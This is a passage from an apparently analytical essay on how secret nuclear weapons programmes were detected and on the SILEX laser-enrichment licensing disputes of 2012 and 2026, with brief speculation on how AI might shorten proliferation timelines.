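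The 2002 accusation also helped end the 1994 agreement. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003. When an unofficial American delegation visited a year later, the 8,000 spent fuel rods that the IAEA had been watching were gone from their pond, and North Korean scientists said they had reprocessed all of them in six months. Inspectors had caught the country fourteen years before it tested its first bomb in October 2006.

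North Korea's programme was detected, but the country built a bomb anyway. Other governments had time to negotiate, threaten or attack. They tried the first two, but North Korea was willing to bear more pressure than they were willing to apply. Much of the debate about AI and proliferation concerns whether a secret programme could still be detected, but detection matters only if someone is able and prepared to act on it.

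### Khan's customers

Khan's network stayed secret for longer than most of the programmes it supplied. It was selling centrifuge technology by 1987, but the public did not learn the extent of its sales until 2003 and 2004. American and British intelligence had infiltrated it some years earlier and chosen to watch it for a while. In October 2003 the two governments had a German ship diverted to Italy, where officials removed centrifuge parts bound for Libya.

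Libya had revived its nuclear work in 1995. It was already in secret talks with Britain and the United States when they had the ship diverted, and it renounced its weapons programme that December. Historians disagree about whether the seizure made Qaddafi give up the programme or only hastened a decision he had mostly made. The evidence came from Libya's purchases. Libya had assembled very little, so there was no working plant for a satellite or an inspector to find.

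Iran's programme was older and more serious. Iran began centrifuge work in 1985 and bought plans from Khan's network in 1987. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, announced that the government was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. American intelligence probably already knew something about Natanz. Inspectors visited the site in February 2003 and found a small pilot plant and a much larger one under construction.

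Iran could argue that it did not yet have to declare Natanz, because it was still under the old rule on design information and no nuclear material had arrived. The breaches that inspectors later documented mostly involved uranium that Iran had secretly imported and experimented with. Iran says its programme has always been peaceful, while the IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003.

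The next secret plant came to light much sooner. In September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, a few days after Iran had told the IAEA of a new plant. Work there had begun in about 2006, and no centrifuge had yet enriched uranium. Iran was by then among the most closely watched countries, so Fordow is better evidence of what intelligence services can do against a known suspect than of what they would notice elsewhere.

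The exposure of Khan's network led to further reforms. In April 2004 the Security Council required all states to outlaw the supply of nuclear weapons technology to non-state groups and to control their exports. Allison and Herzog write that inspectors and intelligence agencies also began to combine trade, shipping and open-source data to look for suspicious purchases. Braun and Chyba doubted that export controls would be enough. They feared "proliferation rings", in which developing countries trade nuclear and missile technology among themselves and eventually no longer need suppliers in the industrial world.

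### Syria

According to American intelligence officials, Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert in about 2001 with help from North Korea. Israel bombed it in September 2007, before it had started operating. In April 2008 the United States publicly released its evidence, which included satellite images and photographs taken inside the building. Syria said the building had no nuclear purpose. It had cleared the ruins by the time inspectors arrived that June, but the IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor.

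The case supports Braun and Chyba's fear that poor states could help one another, but it is a single case, and the rings have not multiplied as they expected. The case also reflects poorly on the inspection system. Syria had a safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol in force, and the IAEA apparently learned of the reactor only after its destruction. Israel and the United States had kept what they knew to themselves, as had the governments that suspected Iraq in the 1980s.

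### How long discovery took

The table gives the year each programme began and the year outsiders learned the essential facts about it. Many of the starting dates are approximate, because a programme's start can be dated from a decision, a purchase or a building. The starting date for North Korea's plutonium programme is the first reprocessing. Counting from the construction of the reactor would make the gap between the two dates about nine years longer.

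| Programme | Began | Came to light | Delay | What exposed it | Before a weapon existed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | about 1982 | 1991 | about 9 years | Defector, inspections after a war | Yes |
| North Korea, plutonium | 1989 | 1992 | 3 years | Inspections | Probably |
| North Korea, enrichment | 1998 or earlier | 2002 | 4 years or more | Intelligence | Uncertain |
| Libya | 1995 | 2003 | 8 years | Intelligence, seized purchases | Yes |
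| Iran, first programme | 1985 | 2002 | 17 years | Exile group, then inspections | Yes |
| Iran, Fordow | about 2006 | 2009 | about 3 years | Intelligence | Yes |
| Syria | about 2001 | 2007 | about 6 years | Intelligence, imagery | Yes |

The doubt about North Korea's enrichment comes partly from Khan, who reportedly told Pakistani investigators that he had seen what he took to be three nuclear warheads on a visit there in 1999, according to Braun and Chyba. If he was right, North Korea already had a plutonium bomb when its second programme was discovered.

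The median delay before detection is about six years. Outsiders found most of these programmes in time, largely because weapons projects took even longer, about 17 years on average for the later successes in Hymans's count. If AI cut the time a state needs to five years and detection got no faster, a typical programme would be found only after it had succeeded. A hurried programme might attract more attention because it would have to buy and build more at once, but nobody has a case from which to estimate how much more.

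The first evidence of these programmes came more often from people or purchases than from the physical size of a plant. Size mattered at Yongbyon, and satellite images helped to confirm several other cases, but size played a smaller part overall than the earlier discussion of industrial footprint might suggest. A smaller plant would not have stopped the Iraqi engineer from talking or kept Libya's parts off that ship. AI that let a state manage with fewer specialists and fewer foreign suppliers would therefore hinder detection more than AI that only made the building smaller.

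The table can include only programmes that have been found. It leaves out any that are still secret, and a small one that its government abandoned may never come to light, so the true average delay could be much longer. South Africa, for example, built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the treaty, and the full story emerged only in 1993, when the government chose to disclose it. NTI notes that this declaration was among the events that persuaded the IAEA to look harder for undeclared material. Many governments had, however, suspected a weapons programme since 1977, when Soviet and American satellites spotted a test site in the Kalahari desert.

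Since 1991, no state has tested its first bomb without other governments already knowing that it had a nuclear programme capable of producing one. This is somewhat reassuring, because if long and successful concealment were common, we would expect at least one surprise test by now. The argument is stronger for complete arsenals than for small stocks of material, which a state could keep for years without testing anything.

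### Iran after the strikes

Until June 2025 inspectors could regularly measure Iran's declared stock of enriched uranium, even though Iran had restricted much of their other work. On 12 June Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the agency planned to inspect it on 13 June. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined in on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn its inspectors.

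Inspectors returned to Iran in August 2025. By 27 February 2026 they had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power station in the early stages of construction, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). They had not visited any of the bombed facilities. The next day the United States and Israel attacked again, mainly hitting Iran's leadership and armed forces but also damaging some nuclear-related sites. Since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

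The table below draws mostly on the IAEA's June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*. The November accounts of the agency's work describe the same gaps.

| Subject | What inspectors can establish |
|---|---|
| Bushehr power plant | They can verify it, and did so in June and September 2026 |
| Bombed enrichment plants | They can see activity in satellite images but cannot confirm its purpose |
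| New plant at Isfahan | They do not know its exact location, or whether it holds nuclear material |
| Enriched uranium | They have an estimate for 13 June 2025, and cannot confirm its size, composition or whereabouts since |
| Centrifuges | They have had no access to the workshops that make them since February 2021 |
| Undeclared sites | They cannot give credible assurance that none exist, because Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 |

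The last two gaps opened more than four years before the bombing. Iran reduced inspectors' access after the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018, so peace alone would not restore inspectors' full knowledge of the programme. They would also have to reconstruct what Iran made and moved in the years when they could not look.

Diplomacy has so far failed to get inspectors back in. In June 2026, after an interim deal between the United States and Iran, IAEA head Rafael Grossi signalled that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites. *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Iran said this would happen only after a final agreement. By November the talks were deadlocked. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the agency was "increasingly concerned" about the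 Isfahan plant.

Iran argues that it cannot reopen the sites while the United States threatens to bomb them again. It says that what inspectors learn could guide the next attack, since the United States sits on the IAEA's board. The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this stonewalling, and point out that Grossi sees no technical obstacle to a visit, as The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports. The IAEA says Iran's legal obligations continue regardless. Iran's fear is still understandable, because Israel and the United States have bombed sites that it had declared and opened to inspectors. Inspection depends on states believing that openness makes them safer, and the war has made that harder to believe, both for Iran and for other governments deciding how much to declare.

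The uranium is the most urgent problem. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60% uranium-235, and the agency had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. No other state without nuclear weapons has enriched uranium to this level under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, has said the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026). The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of such material, but nobody has checked it for almost a year and a half. It probably survived the 2025 strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Early in 2026 satellite images showed vehicles coming and going at the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it, but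 not what they were carrying.

Intelligence services have a fair record of finding enrichment plants, and bombing can destroy them. Enriched uranium that has already left the plant is harder to find, because storing it doesn't require the power, staff or steady purchases that can reveal a plant. It also shortens the time needed to make a bomb, because much of the enrichment work is done. Iraq tried to exploit this in 1990, when it began a crash effort to make a bomb from the highly enriched uranium fuel in its safeguarded research reactors, but the Gulf War interrupted it. If a state already has a stock of enriched uranium, the location of that material matters more in the short run than whether AI can find a cheaper way to make it.

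## The dispute over SILEX laser enrichment, 1990s to 2012

A better way to enrich uranium could matter a great deal in the longer run, and SILEX is the nearest thing to a real example. A small Australian company developed this laser process in the 1990s, while the United States was giving up on its own laser programme. By 2012 an American licensee had permission to build a commercial plant, and physicists and arms-control experts were warning that the process could let a country enrich uranium in secret. Hardly anyone in the dispute knew how the process worked, because the American government had classified it. If AI ever produces a promising new enrichment process, outsiders will probably have to judge it with similarly little knowledge of how it works.

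### The government programmes that came first

The isotopes of an element absorb light at slightly different wavelengths. In laser isotope separation, a precisely tuned laser excites one isotope but not the others, and a further step separates them. Engineers hoped that lasers would separate uranium-235 far more cleanly than centrifuges do.

The American government pursued laser enrichment from the early 1970s. According to James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, the programme ran for 27 years and cost more than $2 billion. USEC, a private company that the government had created to lead American enrichment, abandoned the programme in 1999. Acton became one of the main critics of how the United States handled SILEX.

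Mark Raizen, a physicist at the University of Texas, thinks the government programme ended mainly because its lasers were too expensive and complicated. He said so in *The Benefits and Risks of Laser Isotope Separation*, a 2012 debate with Francis Slakey, a Georgetown University physicist who was also associate director of public affairs at the American Physical Society (APS). SILEX might avoid some of the programme's difficulties because it works on a chemical compound of uranium rather than on uranium atoms.

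Slakey and Cohen write that more than 20 countries had dabbled in laser enrichment, without much success. According to *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?* in The National Interest, Iraq, Iran and South Korea all did some of this work in secret. There is no public evidence that any country has used lasers to make enough HEU for a bomb. The principle of laser enrichment had been public for decades by then, and the money and time went into trying to build equipment that could use it at a bearable cost.

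### From an Australian company to an American secret

Silex Systems apparently began its research as a purely private venture. Its first American partner was USEC, which joined when the United States wanted to replace gaseous diffusion, an enrichment method from the Second World War. The Australian and American governments had to sign an agreement before the technology could be brought to the United States, and they did so in 1999.

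American law required the State Department to assess the proliferation risks of that agreement. Slakey quotes several passages from what appears to be this assessment. According to these passages, a laser plant might be easier to build undetected and could produce HEU for weapons more efficiently, and the project would probably revive interest in lasers abroad, including among governments looking for an easier route to a bomb.

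The government approved the transfer anyway. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013) explains that a proliferation assessment concentrates on whether the agreement protects the technology well enough and whether the partner country might use American help for weapons. Australia was an easy case on both counts. The government did not have to decide whether the world would be better off if SILEX stayed in the laboratory.

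In 2001 the government classified the process. The Atomic Energy Act lets officials restrict information about making nuclear material no matter who owns it, and The National Interest reports that they had never before used this power on information owned entirely by a private company. Classification made the process harder to steal, but it also meant that outside experts had to base their arguments on the company's public remarks, which they could not check.

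USEC, which had first-hand knowledge of the process, decided in 2003 that SILEX would cost too much to commercialise. General Electric disagreed and acquired the rights in 2006. It merged its nuclear business with Hitachi's in 2007, and the Canadian uranium producer Cameco later joined them in a venture called Global Laser Enrichment (GLE).

GLE applied in 2009 for a licence to build a commercial plant in Wilmington, North Carolina. By August 2011, General Electric had tested the process for two years and planned to spend $1 billion on the plant, according to Physics Today's *Laser uranium enrichment provokes nuclear bomb fears* (2011). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants in the United States, issued the licence on 25 September 2012, but GLE had still not committed to building the plant. Two companies that knew the secret details had disagreed about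 whether the process would be profitable, so outsiders were unlikely to be able to settle the question.

### The argument that satellites would miss the plants

Slakey and Linda Cohen, an economist at the University of California, Irvine, brought the dispute to a wide scientific audience in March 2010 with an article in Nature. They argued that enrichment plants were becoming so cheap and small that satellites would hardly be able to detect them. A very small building may go unnoticed during construction, and a plant that needs little electricity may give off little heat and have no visible power supply of its own.

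Their evidence about SILEX came from the company, which had said a SILEX plant would take up 75% less space than a centrifuge plant and use substantially less energy. They added that centrifuge plants were already hard to find, citing the recent example of Iran's plant at Fordow. That June, the American Physical Society reported that Robert Rosner, a former director of Argonne National Laboratory, agreed that a SILEX plant would be easy to conceal.

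They also argued that the public would gain almost nothing in return. They estimated that enrichment for American reactors cost about $1.8 billion a year. If SILEX halved that cost and households received the whole saving, each would save about 66 cents a month. Under more generous assumptions, twice as much nuclear power would raise the saving to $1.32, and heavier use of enrichment as uranium ore became more expensive would add another 53 cents, for a total of $1.85. Slakey gave that figure at a briefing in Washington two years later. But Silex Systems itself expected to win at most a quarter of the market within 15 years, which reduced the saving to 45 cents at best.

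This part of the argument holds up well. Acton strengthens it by pointing out that the most expensive supplier sets the price of enrichment, so a cheaper producer would keep most of the gain. But Slakey and Cohen left out one public benefit, a secure domestic supply. America's share of the enrichment market fell from 39% in 1995 to 14% in 2008, and a government might reasonably pay to reverse that decline even if electricity bills stayed the same.

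The claims about size have proved less accurate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported in 2013 that the planned plant would be only a third to a half smaller than a comparable centrifuge plant and would use a similar amount of energy. Its main building would cover about 600,000 square feet, almost a third of the area of K-25, and parts of it would be about 160 feet high.

The claim about efficiency had meanwhile become stronger as it was repeated. In 2006 a Silex executive said that the process might be anywhere from 1.6 to 16 times as efficient as first-generation centrifuges, an old design. Physics Today's *APS questions new uranium enrichment technology* (2012) reports Slakey as saying that SILEX was up to 16 times more efficient than centrifuges, without specifying the first generation. The critics had based their case on the company's advertising. A company has good reason to describe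 its plant as small and efficient when it is looking for investors, and to stress how conspicuous the plant will be when it is applying for a licence.

### How small a secret plant could be

A government that wanted a few bombs would never build a plant as large as the one in Wilmington, so that plant's size doesn't resolve the dispute. Acton made this point in 2012, saying that A. Q. Khan's plant in Pakistan had 3,000 centrifuges and was less than a hundredth of the size of a modern commercial plant. A serious review would therefore have to examine how small a useful laser plant could be.

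Nobody has answered that in public. But if a small laser plant saved the same proportion of space as the commercial one, it would be a third to a half smaller than the cafeteria-sized centrifuge plant that Kemp later described. A plant of that size is already very hard to find, and shrinking it further would make it only a little harder. This estimate could be badly wrong if the laser process scales differently from centrifuges, but it suggests that centrifuges had already created most of the detection problem that critics feared from SILEX.

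The same comparison weakens some of the more specific warnings. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, cited unnamed technical experts who thought that scientists, given a year or two, could use lasers to make enough uranium for a weapon without an industrial-sized plant. Officials had said much the same about centrifuges in 1960. The National Interest suggested that lasers might cut the time Iran needed to produce material for a bomb from a few months to a few weeks. That time depends on a plant's total capacity and its starting stock of uranium, and a government can also shorten it by installing more centrifuges.

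R. Scott Kemp gave the strongest warning. In July 2012 he wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the licence would bring "a watershed moment for nuclear proliferation". *A Watershed Moment for Proliferation* (Loehrke and Cochran, 2012) reproduces the passage. Kemp expected sensitive information to leak and more countries to take an interest in SILEX. He proposed only that the NRC hold back the licence while somebody studied the risks, which he thought would do GLE little harm because it still had years of research ahead.

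Calling SILEX a "watershed" in 2012 is hard to reconcile with Kemp's 2014 argument that most countries could already build a basic centrifuge with ordinary engineers. If he was right, a second and more difficult method should change much less than that word implies. The two claims would be compatible if SILEX were much harder to detect than centrifuges or much better at making HEU. According to Harperdog's *NRC Accused of Ignoring Proliferation Risks With SILEX Enrichment*, Kemp did describe the process as well suited to making nuclear weapons, but the public evidence on both points was thin.

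### Whether the process suits weapons

Raizen was the best-known scientist to defend laser separation in the 2012 debate, although the method he defended was his own. He wanted to use low-power lasers to separate isotopes for medicine, many of which are too scarce and expensive for researchers to explore their uses. He thought the method might even reduce the risk of proliferation, because it could supply a material that would let producers of the most widely used isotope in medical imaging stop using weapon-grade uranium.

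His best guess was that his method would not compete with existing ways of enriching uranium. The method needs atoms with a fairly simple structure, and uranium's is very complex. He also argued that every element has its own chemistry and needs its own lasers, so success with one is little evidence that the method will work with another. Slakey replied that the potential for uranium "may well be there", and urged physicists to pause and examine the risks, as biologists had recently done with research on bird flu.

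Raizen's reply is persuasive about medical isotopes, but it does little to ease concern about SILEX, whose inventors had designed it for uranium from the start. The National Interest raised the possibility that the process could enrich uranium to the low level that reactors need but be too cumbersome to reach weapon grade. If so, most of the alarm was misplaced. But the assessment that Slakey quotes had raised concerns about enrichment to weapon grade, and Acton counted whether SILEX could do this among the things that the public did not know.

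GLE offered a legal assurance rather than a technical one. Ruth Ravitz Smith, who handled its government relations, said controls at the Wilmington plant would keep enrichment below 8%. The NRC added that its inspectors would check. Such limits prevent an American company from making HEU, but they don't affect a foreign government that has built its own copy of the plant.

International inspectors were not well prepared for a laser plant either. In a report quoted by The National Interest, the IAEA admitted that it had very little experience with the technology, since no declared laser plant was operating under its safeguards. It described its guidelines for laser enrichment as obsolescent. The American government had also left GLE's laser development and testing areas off the list of sites it opened to the agency. At those sites, the IAEA could have learned how to inspect a laser plant before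 any other country built one.

### Whether the secret would keep

GLE maintained that few countries could copy SILEX even if they tried. It had commissioned an outside review of the proliferation risks but did not publish it. According to Smith, the reviewers concluded that a commercial SILEX plant would pose no greater risk than a centrifuge plant, and that the technology was well beyond the abilities of countries hoping to build a bomb. An expert whom the company allowed to read the review said its main argument was that laser enrichment is much harder than centrifuge enrichment.

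The decades of failed laser programmes support that argument. The review adds little support, because only four of its seven pages were analysis and the other three were biographies of its authors. Acton called a four-page analysis "insulting" and contrasted it with the almost 200-page study that the Department of Energy had produced on the Bush administration's nuclear energy plans.

The company's supporters also trusted it to keep secrets. Atomic Insights' *Non-proliferation Community Working To Hamper Innovation*, a post on a pro-nuclear blog, pointed to General Electric's long record of guarding its recipes for plastics. The company had a strong incentive to prevent leaks, since one would destroy a competitive advantage worth decades of profit. Acton did not doubt that GLE vetted its staff, but he was concerned that it would have to prevent leaks for as long as the plant ran, possibly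 against repeated attempts by foreign governments. Khan had taken centrifuge plans from Urenco even though it also had commercial reasons to protect them.

A country that stole the plans would still have to build the plant. Robert Shaw, an export-control specialist at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, thought that much of the equipment for SILEX might have to be custom-made. An order for a part with no other use would then reveal what the buyer was building. Slakey, though a critic of the project, gave this view some support when he said that only about half a dozen manufacturers in the world could make certain components, although the lasers were easy to acquire.

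Libya's purchases exposed its nuclear programme, so a bottleneck of this kind could be valuable. But a supplier has to recognise a suspicious order, which is harder when the process is classified and a manufacturer abroad doesn't know what it requires. American rules oblige exporters to seek a licence if they have reason to suspect a weapons programme, even if the item isn't on a control list. These rules would help only if the supplier was subject to them and had some grounds for suspicion.

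### Announcing that it works

Even if a company kept all its designs secret, its success could reveal that laser enrichment was practical. Some of the governments that had tried the method gave up because they didn't know whether more work would ever make it worthwhile, and a profitable plant would answer that question. Charles Ferguson, then president of the Federation of American Scientists, is quoted on the blog Law in Action as thinking that the most important piece of knowledge had already leaked, because other countries could see that serious companies now considered the method practical.

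Several people who wrote to the NRC made the same argument. One added that a bomb-maker doesn't need a process to be profitable, so a test rig that clearly worked could do damage by attracting interest long before a commercial plant opened, even if none ever did.

Such a signal would probably save a country less time than knowing something about American progress with centrifuges, which Union Carbide thought could save two or three years. This is because knowledge of that progress could include much more than the fact of success.

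The licence was also weak evidence that the process was commercially viable. The NRC had judged the proposed plant safe and secure, and said explicitly that commercial viability played no part in its decision. Foreign experts could see that USEC had dropped the process and that GLE had not yet committed to building a plant.

Other countries had not waited for an American success before trying lasers. South Korea's laser experiments dated from 2000, and Iran had announced laser work before GLE obtained its licence. The Hudson Institute's *From Rags to Enriches* complained that arms-control experts seemed more upset about the American project than about Iran's. Their reaction was defensible, because an American success would be more credible than an Iranian boast and would influence more governments. Still, Iran's interest shows that the promise of lasers was enough to attract at least some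 of the countries that people worried about most.

An AI system that found a new process would create the same problem more directly. SILEX took years of visible testing, and a company had to decide how much to reveal at each stage. If someone published a claim that an AI had found a workable method, other governments would learn that such a method existed, even with the details removed.

### The case for restraint

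Before the dispute over the licence began, Acton had made a more general argument in *Nuclear Power, Disarmament and Technological Restraint* (2009). He proposed that governments take proliferation fully into account in their energy policies, and ask whether some technologies are too dangerous to use even if they are profitable. As the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains, he compared proliferation risk to carbon emissions. A company that commercialises a sensitive technology keeps the profits, while everyone else bears the risk. Nick Bostrom later advised against research on laser enrichment too.

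Acton distinguishes three policies a country can adopt towards a new nuclear technology: develop it and refuse to share it, sell it with conditions, or leave it alone and encourage others to do the same. The United States tried the third with reprocessing from 1976. Most countries don't reprocess their spent fuel today, but France, Japan, Russia and Britain chose to. Reprocessing is also expensive, so nobody can say how much the American example influenced the countries that abstained.

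Even Ferguson, who wanted a review, thought it was only a matter of time before somebody else developed laser enrichment if the United States did not. Slakey and Cohen argued that the technology could still be contained, because enrichment technologies had historically reached dangerous governments only after somebody had shown that they worked on an industrial scale. Delay would therefore be useful even if the technology eventually arrived.

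Their account of the history fits successful programs better than it fits attempts. Several governments tried laser enrichment long before anyone had proved it worked, and most of the countries that built centrifuges developed their own. But the point about delay doesn't depend on the history. If an American refusal really delayed a proven process by a few years, that delay would have been worth having.

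Rejecting the plant might have helped the technology spread. If the NRC had turned it down, Silex Systems, an Australian company, could have tried to take its technology to another country. Acton asked whether the United States could have prevented that, and left the question open. A plant in North Carolina would at least have operated under American secrecy rules. Acton never claimed to know that the risks outweighed the benefits, and he told The National Interest that he was not necessarily against the technology, but he thought it "crazy" to commercialise it before anyone had done the analysis.

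Slakey and Cohen wanted Congress to discourage work on enrichment technology, and they wrote in Nature that an NRC review would discourage companies from doing the research at all. The company's supporters could therefore suspect that the call for a review was an attempt to stop the project, and in this case they were partly right.

### The petition and the licence

In November 2010 the APS petitioned the NRC to require every applicant for an enrichment or reprocessing plant to include an assessment of the proliferation risks. The petition, which Slakey filed, covered new nuclear technologies in general. He told Physics World that lasers were one example of a trend towards smaller and more efficient plants. The magazine also quoted Richard Lester of MIT, who had written his doctoral thesis on laser enrichment more than 30 years earlier. Lester thought the technology might have become significantly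 easier for a would-be proliferator to use, and that it was entirely appropriate for the NRC to look into it.

The NRC received 2,389 comments, and almost all supported the petition. Most were copies of the same email, so the 50 individual letters in favour are a better measure of informed support. These included letters from members of Congress and arms-control groups. Two letters opposed the petition, one of them from the nuclear industry.

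In September 2012, 19 nonproliferation experts wrote to the NRC asking it to formally assess the proliferation risks before issuing the licence, according to SpaceWar's *Nuclear Proliferation Risks Of Laser Enrichment Require Fuller NRC Review* (2012). The NRC issued the licence that month without the assessment, while its staff were still considering the petition. A month later the staff recommended that the commissioners reject the petition, and the commissioners did so in May 2013, according to *Addressing Proliferation Concerns within the Existing NRC Regulatory Framework*.

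Part of the dispute concerned the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids the NRC to license a plant that would be "inimical to the common defense and security". Slakey and Cohen took this to cover a technology that could help other countries build bombs in secret. GE-Hitachi cited a 2005 decision in which the NRC had declined to consider proliferation, but Slakey and Cohen replied that the decision rested on a different law, about environmental impacts. The NRC did not dispute that it had to protect national security, but held that its existing rules on guards, secrecy, accounting and exports already did so, and that the Act did not require a separate assessment of proliferation.

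It also argued that companies were poorly placed to assess proliferation because they have no access to intelligence about other governments' activities. This was a good objection to the petition as written, and GLE's seven-page review supports it. A company would also be judging its own project. But the APS had anticipated the problem and suggested that the NRC's staff could review each assessment with other agencies.

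The table shows how the NRC answered the main questions that the APS and its supporters raised.

| Question | The NRC's answer | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Could an operator easily alter a plant to divert material? | Licensees must account for their uranium, and inspectors check | What a foreign government could do with its own plant |
| Could someone build and run a plant undetected? | It knew of no technology too small or efficient to detect | How small a useful laser plant could be |
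| Does the technology need unusual parts that others could track? | It follows international export-control lists and shares information with other agencies | Whether SILEX needs such parts |
| Would commercial success attract imitators? | Its licensing process does not consider this, and classification protects the details | How much it helps others to know that the process works |
| Would a refusal send the technology abroad? | Possibly, but its licensing process does not consider this | Where it would go, and under what controls |

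The answers mostly concern a licensed plant in the United States, but the critics were worried about copies elsewhere. The NRC was also more confident about detection than the public evidence supported. It expected laser plants to give off distinctive environmental traces, and a GLE official had said something similar in 2010, but neither explained what the traces were. They may have had good classified evidence.

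The NRC's broader defence was that proliferation policy belonged to the President, Congress and the State Department, which had already considered SILEX for the 1999 agreement. By the time of the licence, that assessment was thirteen years old and predated all of General Electric's work on the process. Acton says the executive branch ignored the issue during the licensing process. Smith insisted the company was coordinating every step with government agencies. Both statements could be true, because officials can supervise how a company protects a secret without asking whether the technology is worth the risk. If anyone in government weighed the benefits against the risks, the result has never been made public.

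The commissioners did concede one point in *Staff Requirements* (Bavol, 2013), the memo that approved the rejection. They told the staff to review the rules periodically to make sure they were adequate for enrichment and reprocessing technologies that the NRC had never licensed. By then GLE had held its licence for almost eight months.

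## What happened to SILEX between its first licence and its second, 2012 to 2026

GLE never built its plant in North Carolina. It gave up the licence on 5 January 2021, after a little over eight years, according to the NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment (GLE)*. The company and its laser process survived, and on 30 November 2026 the NRC licensed GLE to build a different plant, at Paducah in Kentucky. Enough time has passed to check some of the predictions from 2012. SILEX is also an unusually well-documented example of how long a new enrichment process takes to get from the laboratory to a factory, and why.

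### From North Carolina to Kentucky

Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Energy Security Monitor Vol. 1 No. 2* reports that GLE blamed poor market conditions for abandoning its first plans for a plant. The article *SILEX*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also points to low uranium prices. But the technology wasn't ready either. GLE did not complete a pilot-scale demonstration until 2025, so even in a much better market it would have needed years of testing before opening a plant.

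General Electric and Hitachi's joint company eventually left the venture. Since February 2021 Silex has owned 51% of GLE and Cameco has owned 49%.

By then GLE had found a new use for the process. In 2016 the Department of Energy agreed to supply GLE with more than 200,000 tonnes of depleted uranium, or tails, left over from decades of gaseous diffusion at Paducah. The tails still contain some uranium-235. GLE plans to start by enriching them only to the natural level and selling the product in competition with newly mined uranium. The tails would supply the plant for about 30 years. CSIS thinks centrifuges could not enrich them economically.

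The enrichment market recovered after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Long-term contract prices have roughly tripled since then, to about $180 per SWU, according to Silex's investor presentation *Commercialising Next-Generation Laser Enrichment Technology* (2026). The United States will allow no more imports of enriched uranium from Russia from 2028. Russia supplied about a quarter of the enrichment that American reactor operators bought in 2025.

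GLE bought a site next to the old Paducah diffusion plant in November 2024. In 2025 it ran its test equipment in North Carolina for about five months (World Nuclear News, *GLE completes landmark laser technology demonstration*). That October an outside company confirmed that the process had reached level 6 on a nine-level scale of technological readiness, which Nuclear Engineering International explains as a pilot-scale demonstration under relevant conditions. Designing and demonstrating full-size equipment belongs to level 7, which GLE was still working on in August 2026, so CSIS goes too far when it describes the technology as demonstrated at industrial scale. Silex had a direct interest in the result, since the confirmation entitled it to a $5 million payment from GLE.

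The 2026 licence allows GLE to perform up to 6 million SWU a year and to produce up to 2,000 tonnes of natural-grade uranium, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026). GLE may not enrich uranium beyond 8%. At full output, the plant could supply about 43 large reactors, which is equivalent to almost half the enrichment American operators bought in 2025. The Commonwealth of Kentucky's *Global Laser Enrichment Announces Single Largest Investment in Western Kentucky History* (2026) puts the cost at $1.76 billion, compared with the $1 billion General Electric had planned to spend on the North Carolina plant.

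GLE aims to start production in 2030, but Mercer (2026) notes in *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years* that its owners have not yet decided to build. They may be some way from deciding. Silex's *Full Year Operational Update* (August 2026) describes them as still working out what a feasibility study should cover and what would justify the investment. GLE nonetheless plans to begin construction in 2027, which leaves little room for delay. Starting production in 2030 looks optimistic because the plant's full-size equipment is still under development. Even on GLE's schedule, the plant would not reach full output until 2036.

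### Proliferation in the second review

The NRC again granted the licence without taking up the question of proliferation, which had divided people in 2012. In March 2026 it published a draft of its *Environmental Impact Statement for the Global Laser Enrichment, LLC License Application* (2026). The draft lists nonproliferation, IAEA safeguards and the technical readiness of laser enrichment among the public concerns that the staff considered outside its scope. The NRC's parallel safety review covered whether the application met the agency's regulations, and the commissioners had decided in 2013 that those regulations did not require a proliferation assessment.

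Will Herrick, a Kentucky resident whose parents had worked on isotope separation during the Second World War, also raised the subject in *Comments of Will Herrick On Behalf of Kentucky Resources Council On GLE-PLEF-EIS* (2025). He argued that laser plants are small and easy to hide, and that a country should not make such a technology cheaper to acquire. Two Kentucky environmental groups endorsed his comments. Some of his other points were weaker, such as his belief that the plant's output would be about twice what one reactor uses.

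Far fewer people took part this time. The NRC received ten written submissions, one of them late, whereas the physicists' petition had drawn 50 individual letters of support and many copied emails. The two requests were different, but the plant GLE now hopes to build uses the same process.

The commissioners' 2013 concession did not cover SILEX, the technology that had prompted the argument. It applied only to what Bavol called "technologies the NRC has not previously licensed", and the NRC had licensed SILEX in 2012.

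An environmental review is an odd place to judge what foreign governments might do with a technology, and the NRC has always said that the question belongs to other parts of government. But the State Department's assessment for the agreement with Australia was 27 years old when the second licence was issued. After the 2025 demonstration, CSIS was still asking for a comprehensive public assessment of the proliferation risks, and it complained that many current debates rely on analyses of earlier laser experiments.

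### How the predictions turned out

Silex's own forecast was the least accurate. Around 2010, the company expected to win up to a quarter of the enrichment market within 15 years. By around 2025, it had a pilot plant but no commercial production.

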